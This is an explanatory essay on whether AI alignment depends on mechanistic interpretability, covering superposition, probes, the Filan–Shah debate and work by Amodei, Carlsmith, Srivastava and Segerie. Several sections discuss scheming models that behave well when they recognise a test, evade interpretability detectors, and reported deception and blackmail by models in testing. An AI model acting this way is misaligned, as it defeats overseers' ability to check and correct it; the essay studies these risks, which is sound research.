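# Is AI alignment very hard without mechanistic interpretability, and is interpretability itself achievable?

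## What the claim says and where it came from

Some AI safety researchers hold that aligning an advanced AI system with confidence will be impossible or very difficult until people can read the computations inside it. Others reply that reading those computations is itself so hard that no plan for safe AI should depend on it. Alignment here means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations outside its training and testing. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it, ideally in terms a person can check. How much alignment needs interpretability is a separate question from how much interpretability is achievable in time. People who think alignment depends heavily on interpretability have more reason to worry if the field fails.

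### What there is to read inside a network

Programmers write ordinary software line by line and can usually explain why a given line is there. The developers of a neural network instead choose an arrangement of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes on the results. The weights start out random. The developers run an example through the network, measure how far the output is from the one they wanted, calculate what small change to each weight would reduce the error, and make all those changes at once. They repeat this a very large number of times, until the outputs are good. They can then look up the value of every weight, but the values don't show what any of the weights is for.

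The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the field's ambition as specifying a network's computation completely, possibly in a form as explicit as pseudocode (a program written in structured plain language). This goal is usually called full reverse engineering. Most work aims lower and uses a few concepts that can be explained with a toy network.

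When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, its *activations*. Each position in that list is a *neuron*. A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of possible activations. Suppose a layer has two neurons but has to represent three objects that a picture may contain: cats, cars and clocks. Training could give them directions 120 degrees apart, (1, 0) for a cat, (−0.5, 0.87) for a car and (−0.5, −0.87) for a clock. A later layer detects a cat by measuring how far the activations point along the cat direction. A picture of only a cat gives a reading of 1 for cat and −0.5 for each of the other objects, and a standard operation that replaces negative numbers with zero removes the false readings. A picture with a cat and a car gives 0.5 for each, so the network identifies the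 right objects but at half strength.

*Superposition* is the hypothesis that real networks store many more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. Bereska and Gavves describe the toy model behind the idea. A list of features x is mapped to a smaller hidden layer h = Wx, and the network is trained to reconstruct x as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the sum of aᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where aᵢ is the importance of feature i. With five features and two hidden neurons, the network represents more of the five as they become rarer, because overlapping features interfere only when they occur together. A large layer has room for many overlapping features because the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a layer of n neurons grows exponentially with n.

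This makes the network harder to interpret. In the toy example, the first neuron takes a non-zero value for all three objects, so no single label fits it. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*, and Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that fires for images of either cats or cars. They point out that if every neuron stood for one thing, understanding a network would be as tractable as going through its neurons and their connections.

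Researchers have several tools for working around this. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one property. Trained on enough pictures with and without cats, it would find the direction (1, 0). A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. The 2025 review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists this tendency to pick up correlations rather than causes as one of the field's difficulties. *Steering* tests for causes more directly by adding or subtracting a direction and observing how the behaviour changes. If enough of (1, 0) is added, the later layers proceed as if a cat were in the picture. Both tools require researchers to know what they are looking for. A *sparse autoencoder* is meant to find features without that knowledge. It is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features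 from a large dictionary, and ideally it would turn the two numbers of the toy layer back into three labelled entries. A *circuit* is a set of connected features or neurons that together carry out an identifiable step of computation, such as the features for whiskers and pointed ears and the weights that connect them to "cat".

Treating features as directions is a working assumption with known exceptions. Bereska and Gavves report that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles, and use those circles for calendar arithmetic. They also describe an apparent exception that turned out to fit the assumption. Researchers probing a network that plays the board game Othello first concluded that a simple probe could not recover the board, because they had asked which squares were black or white. A simple probe worked once they asked which squares belonged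 to the player whose turn it was. A failure to read information out of a network can therefore result from how researchers framed the question, as well as from the network itself.

### How strong a claim, and how much understanding

People who say that alignment "needs" interpretability may mean any of three things:

- Alignment is impossible without interpretability. No other method could ever justify trusting a sufficiently capable system.
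- Alignment is much harder without it. Other routes exist, but they are slower, costlier or leave far more risk.
- Interpretability merely helps. It is one useful tool among several, and its absence would be a loss that the others could mostly make up.

Writers often don't settle on one of these versions of the claim. The essay *Transparency and AGI safety* calls work on transparency (an older, broader word for interpretability) "broadly useful, if not necessary" for inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to keep pursuing its training objective when circumstances change. The same essay says artificial general intelligence will probably go fairly well by default. The two views are compatible, but a reader who sees only the word "necessary" will think the essay is much more pessimistic than it is. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that learning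 to read trained networks is urgent because they are opaque. This is also a claim about need that can be made in stronger or weaker forms.

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, the researcher Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), was more careful about how much transparency helps. (Olah led the interpretability team at OpenAI at the time.) In the discussion under the post, Hubinger treats ease of alignment as relative, so one way of building AI can be easier to align than another without either being safe in an absolute sense. He guessed that transparency raises the probability of alignment but said it was unclear by how much. The claims that alignment is "much harder without" interpretability and that interpretability "merely helps" differ only in the size of the effect, which nobody in these early exchanges knew.

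A second scale describes how much understanding would be enough. The lowest standard is a *useful signal*, information from inside the model that improves a decision somebody has to make anyway. The next standard is an *audit*, in which investigators who examine a model should find most of what is wrong with it. The highest standard is a *guarantee* that nothing dangerous is hidden in the network.

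Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has moved down this scale. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, summarized him as having given up hope of full reverse engineering and arguing that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should still help, provided other techniques fill the gaps. Taken literally, those figures mean the tools would miss about a fifth of all occurrences (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), and their usefulness against deception depends on which ones they miss. If deception is among the concepts they can pick up, a system that has to represent it repeatedly over a long task will almost certainly trip the monitor at some point, at least if the misses are independent. Repetition doesn't help if deception belongs to the tenth of concepts that the tools never pick up.

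Much of the confusion in the debate comes from using one standard for what alignment needs and another for what interpretability can achieve. Suppose a probe flags nine in ten of a model's deceptive answers. An advocate who has argued that alignment is impossible without a guarantee might cite the probe as proof that interpretability is achievable, though the probe provides only a fallible signal. A sceptic might cite the missed answers as proof that interpretability is not achievable, even if the developer only wanted help choosing which transcripts a person should read. They agree on every fact about the probe but disagree about what it has to do. An argument that alignment needs interpretability, and that researchers can or cannot achieve it, works only if it refers to the same level of understanding throughout.

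The critic in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* sees no plausible way for the field to strongly solve core problems such as auditing a model for deception, and notes that current explanations fail to account for much of a model's performance. The same critic still thinks the field is a reasonable bet for some resources, so either side could find support by quoting the critic selectively.

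### Filan and Shah in 2020

An early exchange between two alignment researchers, Daniel Filan and Rohin Shah, states both difficulties unusually clearly. Filan was a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which had already announced a post of his on the subject in a news item, *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018). His "An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment" (2020) turned the idea into a plan. He observed that most alignment proposals offer a blueprint for building an aligned system, but he had no favourite. He wanted developers to understand whatever came out of training well enough to tell whether it could cause human extinction and whether it might try. They would check each system this way before deployment and would not deploy a dangerous one.

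Filan thought testing could not do this job because the world is hard to simulate and because a deployed system changes the situations it meets. One of his examples was RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody could factor in 2020. A system might behave well in every test but act differently once it encounters the factorisation, which no tester can produce. He therefore wanted the check to work "zero-shot", before the system has had any chance to do harm. This requires what he called structural definitions, which let an inspector recognise an agent, a belief or a preference from facts available before the system runs. He also wanted the inspection method to be a trusted algorithm, or a network only if someone had already made it transparent and verified it.

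Shah agreed that analysing neural networks was useful and deserved more work, but he disagreed with the explanation of how it would lower the risk of catastrophe. He first objected that it would be very difficult. Despite years of training in computer science, he did not think he understood, mechanistically, how his laptop worked. People had designed the laptop to be intelligible and put great effort into teaching others how its parts function, whereas neural networks have neither advantage.

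Filan answered that only the developers need to understand a system, and that no single developer needs to understand all of it. They need only understand the intermediate parts and how they combine, as laptop makers do. Shah said he would be shocked if anyone could follow a laptop loading a website down to the gates, but he granted that laptops are transparent to their makers in Filan's sense and withdrew the example. He had meant that understanding the system is hard, not that one person must understand everything. He thought a laptop given to nineteenth-century scientists would be a closer analogy, though it overstates the difficulty.

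Shah's argument from cost did not depend on the laptop. By his estimate, training an image classifier cost about $50, while Olah's team had spent perhaps ten person-years understanding one. At $250,000 a year, that comes to $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the cost of training. Correcting for the researchers' time in training (a factor of at most two), tuning (another two) and data collection (perhaps ten) would still leave understanding more than a thousand times as expensive. He expected the problem to get worse with larger networks, because the cost of understanding would grow at least in proportion to their size, and probably faster.

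Filan's reply shows why we shouldn't assume by default that the cost of understanding a network stays in a fixed ratio to the cost of training it. Training costs also grow faster than the network does. According to the scaling laws of the time, a model's error falls with training cost C as C^−0.05 and with the number of parameters N as N^−0.08. Setting the two equal gives C ∝ N^1.6, so the cost of understanding could grow somewhat faster than the network and still keep pace with the cost of training. Shah accepted the estimate and conceded that the relative cost of understanding might even fall, though he doubted it. How much a falling ratio would help depends on where it starts. If the cost of understanding grew only in proportion to N, the ratio would shrink as N^−0.6, and a network would have to be about 30,000 times larger before the ratio fell from 50,000 to 100. Filan agreed that a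 hundredfold cost was probably too much, and said that his goal had always included keeping the cost manageable.

Shah also raised difficulties that were not just a matter of money. He expected trouble once systems use concepts that people lack, and sooner in fields such as protein folding, where human intuition is already weak. Filan conceded that this would make the work harder, but said that a concept, once understood, can be reused in other systems. Shah also warned that every simplified description of a component leaves something out, and that the omitted part can be dangerous, much as code can have bugs even when its programmers understand it. Filan proposed retraining each component to match its description, so that the remaining errors would be unrelated to one another and would lower performance without causing a catastrophe. Shah suspected that descriptions leave things out because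 no good complete ones exist. Filan thought image recognition might be an unfairly hard test case, since planning seemed to him much more likely to use crisp algorithms that people can write down. Neither had evidence that could settle these points, and Filan said that the papers he had cited were not very convincing on their own.

Shah's doubt about the route did not depend on any of this. He argued that trying to determine whether an arbitrary network is dangerous after training is the hardest version of the problem, and that developers would do better to arrange training so that a dangerous network is unlikely to emerge. He found several other ways of preventing catastrophe more plausible than Filan's filter, including laws against building powerful systems, greater caution among researchers, standard batteries of safety tests, and alignment methods that act during training. He also separated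 two claims that Filan's plan combined. Someone can believe that nobody should deploy a powerful system without understanding it, and still doubt that a push for understanding will make developers follow that rule.

A third participant objected that Filan's approach did not require anyone to understand arbitrary networks, since people could build up their understanding step by step, as they had with laptops. Shah agreed that developers could get transparency by assembling a system from small modules they already understood, but he thought they would fall too far behind rivals who trained the whole system at once. Filan's own research tried to make networks modular during training, so that there would be structure to find. Filan also questioned whether the alternatives could work on their own. Adversarial training, in which one system searches for inputs that make another fail, would need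 an adversary with considerable insight into its target. Debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, would need tools that let each debater tell when the other is being deceitful. Shah had already written that optimising for the worst case relied on "magic" interpretability techniques, and that insights gained on the way to mechanistic transparency would probably help other alignment methods even if full transparency proved too hard. He also thought someone could give a convincing demonstration by training a small deceptive system and using mechanistic transparency to show the deception in its workings. Filan accepted most of these uses but disagreed that partial progress would help a law requiring transparency. He pointed out that lawmakers have better options if the technique barely works or is very expensive, and that small improvements don't change this until the technique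 crosses a threshold.

By the end, Shah had conceded that interpretability helps and that other methods rely on it in places, but he did not accept that safety depends on using it as a filter. Filan had conceded that nobody knew whether such a filter was possible, but he thought it plausible and worth attempting, partly because so few people had tried. When another commenter asked whether it could catch every unsafe system, Filan imagined tools that would label each system "OK", "dangerous" or "don't know", and said the question was how often they would have to use "don't know".

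Filan was more critical of the field in a later review of evhub's post. He named tractability as the strongest argument against such work, and he did not expect the Olah team's approach of inspecting neurons and weights by hand to scale. He argued that a network with human-like concepts could still be hard to interpret, since people easily understand human concepts but neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the wiring of the brain. He offered the board game Go as a test. Programs stronger than any human had changed how people play, because players could study the programs' moves and estimated odds of winning. But as far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside the programs.

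## The case that alignment is very hard without reading the model's internals

Filan wanted developers to inspect networks because he did not think testing could tell them how a deployed system would behave. Other writers have since given that worry a more exact form. Put together, their argument runs like this:

1. Training selects networks by how they behave on the training data.
2. Networks that behave alike on that data can compute their answers in different ways, and can therefore act differently elsewhere.
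3. A capable system with bad aims has a reason to behave well whenever someone may be testing it.
4. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of good aims, and developers cannot tell from it whether a training method worked.
5. The network's internals are the only remaining source of evidence.

If all five premises hold, developers who cannot read a network's internals cannot align it with confidence. Few of the writers discussed here would accept the fifth as it stands, and much of the disagreement is about the word "only".

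### Different networks with the same training record

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Are What You Eat* that most current alignment methods work by changing the data a model learns from. Developers add examples of good answers, or they collect people's preferences between answers and reward the model accordingly (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). Both methods shape the network's internal structure only indirectly.

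Suppose a developer trains a system to keep a company's books, and an accountant catches every error in the training ledgers. One network might learn to record transactions accurately, while another might learn to produce whatever books the accountant will approve. Both produce identical ledgers on the training data, so the developer can't tell them apart by their scores. Their ledgers would differ at a firm with a careless accountant, where the second network could get inaccurate books approved. Machine learning researchers call this *underspecification*, meaning that many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well but don't all solve the problem in the same way.

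Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also argue that a bad solution can win when the data do single out the right one. They rely on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that describes which solutions Bayesian inference favours in models such as neural networks. Take a simple, misaligned solution u and a complex, aligned solution v. Each has an average error per example, ℓ, and a complexity, λ, which is lower when many nearby settings of the weights do about equally well. After n training examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of u is roughly

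(λᵥ − λᵤ) log n − (ℓᵤ − ℓᵥ) n.

The reward for simplicity grows with log n, where n is the number of training examples, and the penalty for error grows with n. Enough data will therefore always favour the aligned solution, v, but the simpler, misaligned solution, u, is favoured until then. For example, if u's error is 0.001 higher per example and v is more complex by 50 units, u is favoured until n / log n reaches 50,000, which takes about 670,000 examples.

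This theorem is about Bayesian inference, but developers train networks by making small successive corrections to the weights. As evidence that the result carries over, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments by Carroll and colleagues on small networks that learned to solve regression problems. Training first approached a simple solution and later settled on a more complex one, as the theory would suggest. But the simple solution generalised, while the complex one had memorised the training problems. The experiments support the claim that simplicity matters early in training, but they don't show that the simple solution tends to be the dangerous one. For human values, that remains a conjecture, though a reasonable one given how many exceptions and edge cases they contain.

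### What a clean test record proves

Developers also test the finished model. If a fault appears in a fraction p of uses, the probability that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So after n tests without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about three thousand tests without a failure, and showing that it is below one in ten million takes about thirty million. If each test is an hour of work by an AI agent, thirty million tests take about 3,400 years of running time, though many copies can run at once. At a failure rate of one in ten million, a service with a hundred million uses a day would still fail about ten times a day.

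The bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives a lower bound on the error when they don't. (A black-box method uses only a model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box method also uses its weights or activations.) One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car whose test drives rarely include snow, bought by someone who lives in a snowy region. Suppose a fault's trigger appears in a fraction ε of tests and a fraction δ of real uses, and let L be the extra harm it causes, on a scale from 0 to 1. After m random tests, any estimate of the harm in deployment will, in the worst case, be off by at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m on average. For example, suppose snow appears in one in a million test drives but in half of real trips, and the car either always crashes in snow or never crashes. The true crash rate is then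 either 0.5 or 0, and after 100,000 test drives the estimate can still be off by 0.11 on average.

Testers can also search for inputs that cause bad behavior. Srivastava shows that this doesn't help against a trigger scattered at random over the possible inputs, because each new query has the same small chance of hitting it, whatever the earlier queries returned. But such a trigger is, on average, just as rare in deployment. Srivastava needs a cryptographic construction, in which the deployment environment holds a secret key, to get a trigger that testers cannot find but that real use always sets off. These proofs show that somebody could build a network that black-box testing can't rule out, but they don't show how often ordinary training produces anything like it.

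Srivastava also calculates that about 1.5 million samples are enough for a white-box tester to estimate the harm to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, if the tester has a probe that is right 90% of the time on both triggered and untriggered inputs. The comparison is somewhat tilted towards white-box methods, because this tester can draw samples from deployment, which the black-box testers can't, and starts with a probe that already recognises the trigger. Somebody who knew that snow was the problem and had data from snowy roads could learn a great deal without examining the network's internals.

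### Systems that can recognise a test

The car in the snow has no aims to hide. A system that can tell when it is under test creates a harder problem, because the tests then sample only what it does when it believes that someone is checking. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) describes the general case. As long as something in the interaction gives away that it is an evaluation, two systems can behave identically in every evaluation and differently in deployment, and behavioural evidence alone cannot rule out the bad one. Thirty million clean tests would then bound the failure rate under test and say nothing about the failure rate in use. (Researchers have measured how often current models recognise tests, and the answer affects how much this matters today.)

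Suppose the developer of the bookkeeping system thinks there is a 10% chance that the system is a *schemer*, meaning that it behaves well as part of a plan to gain power later. If an honest system would always pass the whole battery of tests and a schemer would pass 95% of the time, a pass lowers the developer's estimate only to about 9.5%. If a schemer would also always pass, the estimate stays at 10% however many tests the developer runs.

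The same problem affects attempts to fix the system. Suppose the developer catches it falsifying a ledger, retrains it, and finds no more false ledgers. The retraining may have made the system honest, or it may have made it better at recognising an audit. Both explanations predict the same test results, so the developer can't use them to choose between this training method and another. This is the most serious consequence of the argument, because engineers usually improve a method by seeing where it fails.

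All this applies only to a system that has bad aims, understands its situation and can keep hiding those aims. Without those conditions, the case for reading the model's internals rests on underspecification and rare triggers. These are still problems, but more ordinary ones, because a thorough tester will often find the faults of a system that isn't trying to hide them.

### Amodei's argument from opacity

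Dario Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* reached a similar conclusion from a broader starting point, tracing several risks of AI to the opacity of trained models. When a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another. Developers therefore can't predict harmful behaviour well enough to rule it out. Amodei thought opacity also explained why the debate about deceptive or power-seeking AI was so polarised. Nobody could observe a model thinking deceitfully, so people had only theoretical arguments to go on, which some found compelling and others laughable.

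He extended the argument beyond alignment. People use prompts known as jailbreaks to trick models into giving out dangerous information. Developers can discover a jailbreak only by trying it, but seeing inside the model might let them block jailbreaks systematically. Banks can't use an opaque model for mortgage decisions where the law requires an explanation. Biologists get predictions about proteins from AI without the insight behind them. And if people ever need to know whether an AI system is suffering, they can't rely on what it tells them, because its training may have taught it to say that it is fine. If these points are right, they are good reasons to fund interpretability research whether or not alignment needs it, so they add little to the case that it does.

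His argument about deception is closer to that case. Developers look for deception by talking to models, which Amodei compared to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. The answer may be informative, but nobody should rely on it when deceit is what they are investigating. This is a convincing argument against questioning a model, but a less convincing one against behavioural testing as a whole. Police who suspect someone of terrorism also watch what that person buys and whom they meet, and sometimes offer a fake bomb to see whether the suspect takes it. Anyone who claims that alignment needs interpretability has to explain why equivalent methods would fail with an AI system.

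Amodei hoped for something like a brain scan for models, which would have a high probability of finding tendencies to deceive or seek power, along with many other flaws. Developers would scan a model, train it further to address the problems they found, and scan it again. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, but added that it was not the only way to reduce risk.

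At the time, he wrote that there was no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world conditions. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) lists deception, blackmail, scheming and cheating among the behaviours that developers have now seen, and reports that Anthropic's own models misbehaved in such ways during testing. Tests therefore catch some of the behaviour that developers fear, but it is hard to estimate from those cases how many others the tests missed, and a better deceiver would be harder to catch.

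The 2026 essay also gives reason to rely less on the premise about bad aims. Amodei rejects the view that training will inevitably, or even probably, produce systems that seek power. That view assumes a model single-mindedly pursues one goal, but he says Anthropic's researchers have found that models are psychologically messier, with a range of humanlike characters absorbed from human writing. He worries instead that training is unpredictable, that some of the strange behaviours it produces will be persistent and destructive, and that these may not show up in tests or small-scale use because models behave differently in different circumstances. This version of the argument doesn't require the model to have a master plan, but it also gives less reason to think that tests will systematically fail, since a model with paranoid tendencies isn't necessarily hiding them.

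### Several kinds of transparency

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives opacity a smaller role in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. The central problem he describes is "generalization without room for mistakes". At some point developers will rely on an AI system to turn down a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, and they can't test this by giving it such an opportunity. He doesn't think this alone makes the problem hopeless, and gives the example of his best friend, who he is confident would not kill him given the chance, even though the friend has never had one.

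Carlsmith thinks five further difficulties make the problem worse with AI. Developers may be unable to judge whether complicated behaviour is good, or unable to produce the behaviour they want. They can't create some of the situations that matter, such as a world in which someone has really cured cancer. The system may be working against them, and they can't see how it thinks. Seeing inside the system would also help with most of the other four difficulties.

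Carlsmith breaks the control of an AI system's motivations into four steps. Developers get the system to follow instructions on inputs that are safe to test, make sure it isn't faking, make sure its obedience carries over to dangerous inputs, and give it instructions that rule out going rogue. He thinks preventing the system from faking is the hardest step. A schemer tries to behave exactly as a safe system would, and if it is good enough at this, the two are hard to tell apart by studying behaviour alone. This is the closest Carlsmith comes to the five-premise argument. But he also thinks that even moderate success at transparency could still miss catastrophic scheming, so he doesn't treat interpretability as a sure remedy.

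He also separates three ways to make an AI system more transparent:

- *Open agency* builds an agent from opaque parts that work together in a readable way, much as a company's memos let an outsider follow its plans. A model's written reasoning is the main current example. The text may not reflect what really drives the behaviour, and forcing a system to think in readable steps may make it slower or more expensive.
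- *Interpretability* makes the network itself less opaque. It may be too hard to do thoroughly enough to show that nothing important is missing, and there may be limits in principle if advanced systems use concepts that people can't grasp.
- A *new paradigm* would replace neural networks with something closer to ordinary hand-written software. Nobody has a competitive version of this, and Carlsmith regards it as the most speculative option.

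Only interpretability involves reading the network. Within interpretability, Carlsmith distinguishes mechanistic work from "top-down" techniques, such as a probe that detects lying, which can work without anyone knowing how the network produces the lie.

Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding*, want developers to treat interpretability as a design principle rather than a way to diagnose models after the fact. They distrust explanations fitted to a finished model from outside, such as those from SHAP, a popular tool that estimates how much each input contributed to a decision. In one experiment, researchers built a model that decided by race and manipulated SHAP so that it attributed the decisions to a more innocuous factor such as age. Sengupta and colleagues prefer methods that intervene on the computation itself, such as *activation patching*.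 Researchers run a model once on an intact input and once on a corrupted one, then copy activations from the intact run into the corrupted run. If copying one component's activations restores the correct answer, that component helped to cause it.

Sengupta and colleagues would go further and build networks from more modular or sparser parts, which they believe would make the internals easier to read without necessarily reducing performance. That belief about performance is doubtful, since Shah had already objected that developers who build systems this way would fall behind rivals who don't. Sengupta and colleagues also concede that current mechanistic methods are not practical for models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and that researchers can mistake an appealing story about a component for a tested explanation. They give good reasons to want readable networks, but they don't measure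 how often behavioural methods miss what mechanistic ones would find.

### Which premises need interpretability

If the first four premises are true, developers need some evidence of good aims beyond good behaviour under test, but it doesn't follow that this evidence must come from interpretability. Srivastava also lists constraints on a system's architecture, guarantees from training and monitoring in deployment as possible sources. Monitoring would catch the car's trouble with snow after the first few accidents, but it would not be enough for a fault that first appears as a catastrophe, which is the case Carlsmith has in mind.

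A serious programme of behavioural research also makes the fourth premise weaker than it looks. Carlsmith points out that scientists can run far more experiments on an AI system than on any person, quickly and under controlled conditions, and can see how each change to its training affects its behaviour. They can also stage fake opportunities to go rogue, like the policeman's fake bomb. He doesn't think anyone can count on this to fool a system more intelligent than the tester. For less capable systems, a clean record in well-staged tests is stronger evidence than the premise suggests.

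A sound theory of training could also fill the gap. A chemical engineer can predict from the ingredients and conditions what a reaction will produce, without inspecting every molecule. If developers knew which data and training methods reliably produce the honest bookkeeper, they could trust the process without reading each network it produced. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want a science of this kind. They compare AI today to the early steam engine, which tinkerers developed without much theory until higher pressures and temperatures led to fatal accidents and made thermodynamics necessary for safety.

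But someone would have to check the theory. Checking it against how trained networks behave brings back the original problem, at least for networks that might be deceptive. Researchers could test it on systems too weak to deceive anyone, but they would then have to hope that it holds for stronger ones. Or they could look inside some trained networks for the structure it predicts. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues therefore divide their programme into interpretability, which they call learning to read, and control over the patterns in training data, which they call learning to write. Interpretability also depends on the theory. They quote the statistician Sumio Watanabe, who warns that in models of this kind a parameter has no uniquely determined role, so checking the parameters can't show whether the model learned what its designer intended. Without a theory of generalisation, researchers may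 find structure in a network and still not know what the network will do in a new situation. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues admit that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be intractable, which would be a problem for the theory as well as for interpretability.

Controlling only the training data does less. The developer of the bookkeeping system could add ledgers that a careless accountant has approved and penalise the false ones. That would distinguish a network that keeps accurate books from one that merely pleases the accountant, but not from one that keeps accurate books only until it controls the company's bank account, because nobody can safely hand over the account as a training example. There may also be too little data favouring the right solution to outweigh the simplicity of a wrong one. In reinforcement learning, the model's own actions help determine which data it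 sees, so the developer doesn't fully control the data.

So the premises don't establish that mechanistic interpretability is the only way to overcome the difficulty. Its defenders can make a better argument, based on a footnote in Amodei's 2025 essay. Machine learning engineers judge a model on a *test set*, examples kept out of training, because a model can do well on its training examples without having learned the task. Amodei proposes using interpretability as the test set for alignment. Training rewards the appearance of good behaviour, so seeing more good behaviour adds little evidence that the model is aligned. Nobody has trained the model to make its internals look good, so inspecting them provides an independent check.

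On this view, even a poor white-box tool can be more informative than a great many behavioural tests. Suppose the developer who thinks there is a 10% chance of scheming has a tool that flags 60% of schemers and wrongly flags 5% of honest systems. If it flags the model, the probability of scheming rises to 57%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 4.5%. Thirty million behavioural tests would leave it at 10% if a schemer would pass them all. This is a strong reason to think that alignment is much harder without white-box evidence. That evidence doesn't have to come from full reverse engineering, or strictly even from mechanistic interpretability, since a probe that nobody can explain would provide the same evidence if its error rates were really this low.

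An interpretability check stays independent only if developers don't use it for training. Amodei warns against rewarding a model for looking good to interpretability tools, and also against consulting them too often, because each time developers change the training in response to a result, some information about the check leaks into the model. Carlsmith likewise thinks that training on a detector is much more likely to produce hidden scheming than using it only to validate the result, though he expects both to create some pressure toward it. If every version of a model that a developer trains is a schemer, a tool that catches 60% of them will probably catch the first. But if the developer discards each flagged version and trains another, up to ten in all, the chance that a schemer eventually passes is 1 − 0.6^10, or more than 99%, as long as the misses are independent. The developer also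 has to estimate the tool's catch rate, most obviously by testing it on models that researchers have deliberately trained to scheme, and a model that came to scheme on its own may look different inside.

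## The case that alignment does not depend on mechanistic interpretability

Someone can accept that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good aims and still deny that stronger evidence has to come from studying a network's mechanisms. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught courses on AI safety, gave the longest defence of this view in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (August 2023). Neel Nanda had listed twenty ways in which interpretability might make AI safer, and Segerie criticised nearly all of them. He mainly argued that other methods could probably achieve the same goals more easily. For example, a developer can test whether a model gives harmful answers by asking it questions, and people who want AI companies to trust one another can work on governance.

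If Segerie is right, interpretability may help with alignment, but alignment isn't much harder without it. He didn't want the research to stop, but he thought it attracted too many people. At one training programme in June 2023, fourteen of the sixteen final projects were about interpretability.

### Predicting future systems and auditing for deception

Nanda suggested that interpretability could help people predict what future systems will do. His example was *induction heads*, components of a language model that continue a repeated sequence. If B followed A earlier in the text, they predict B when A appears again. Models acquire this ability rather suddenly during training, so other abilities might arrive suddenly too. Segerie replied that researchers could see the jump from outside, by tracking the model's error and checking whether it could copy a random sequence. Looking inside the model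 showed only that induction heads appeared at the same time. He made the same point about *grokking*, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. Researchers observed grokking before they explained it. An explanation could still help someone predict the next jump, but Segerie knew of no case where one had.

Auditing for deception matters more to the argument that alignment needs interpretability. Nanda had thought investigators might catch deception by inspecting random parts of a model. Segerie pointed to one of the best-known circuits of the time, which helps GPT-2 Small, an early language model, complete a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John". The analysis didn't explain why the model was considering those two names, and he couldn't see how finding more such circuits would reveal deception.

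He was equally doubtful about listing all of a model's features and looking for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at recognising danger. A model's awareness of its own situation might consist of ordinary features, such as those for the date, its location and its users' needs, and removing them would make the model less useful.

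Segerie also quoted Evan Hubinger's argument that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when someone inspects it. Just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle, a model might behave well under supervision because that is a good general strategy for gaining influence, without yet having any plan to seize power. This is a serious problem for monitoring activations during tests, but less of one for full reverse engineering, since the weights must still contain whatever would make the model act differently later.

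Even a successful audit might not achieve much. Segerie cited Rohin Shah's argument that if an audit finds a model safe, the model would have been safe anyway, and if it finds a model dangerous, the developer shelves it while a less careful rival builds something similar. He also cited Charlie Steiner's point that developers who find a fault must understand it well enough to fix it, because a second attempt with the same methods will probably fail in the same way. Both arguments also apply to behavioural audits. Steiner's is even a reason to want interpretability, if it can explain faults that tests only reveal.

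Segerie predicted that if Google DeepMind ever announced that it had found deception in a language model, it would probably not have relied on interpretability alone, and was far more likely to have used ordinary prompting. A month later, he publicly debated his post with Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, in *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* (Segerie and Bushnaq, 2023). Segerie claimed early support for this prediction from a Center for AI Safety paper on monitoring whether Cicero, an AI system that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, was lying. The paper used no interpretability. Bushnaq agreed that most published interpretability work was very bad at what it was meant to do.

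Two years later, Segerie's expectation about where safety gains would come from was holding up. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credited them mostly to behavioural evaluations, adjustments to training and sound software design. His main example was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem in its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's later training and its standing instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody used circuit analysis or any other mechanistic method. This is a significant concession, because Potts works on interpretability and was defending the field. But the sycophancy was visible in the model's behaviour, so the case is weak evidence about whether behavioural methods would catch a model that was trying to deceive its testers.

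### How much a good explanation would prove

Ryan Greenblatt, the critic in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, had abandoned a similar post after reading Segerie's. He thought Segerie undervalued speculative research and went too far in extending his doubts about mechanistic work to all methods that use a model's internals. In the dialogue, Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, both of Redwood Research, pressed Nanda on how complete an explanation must be to help with safety.

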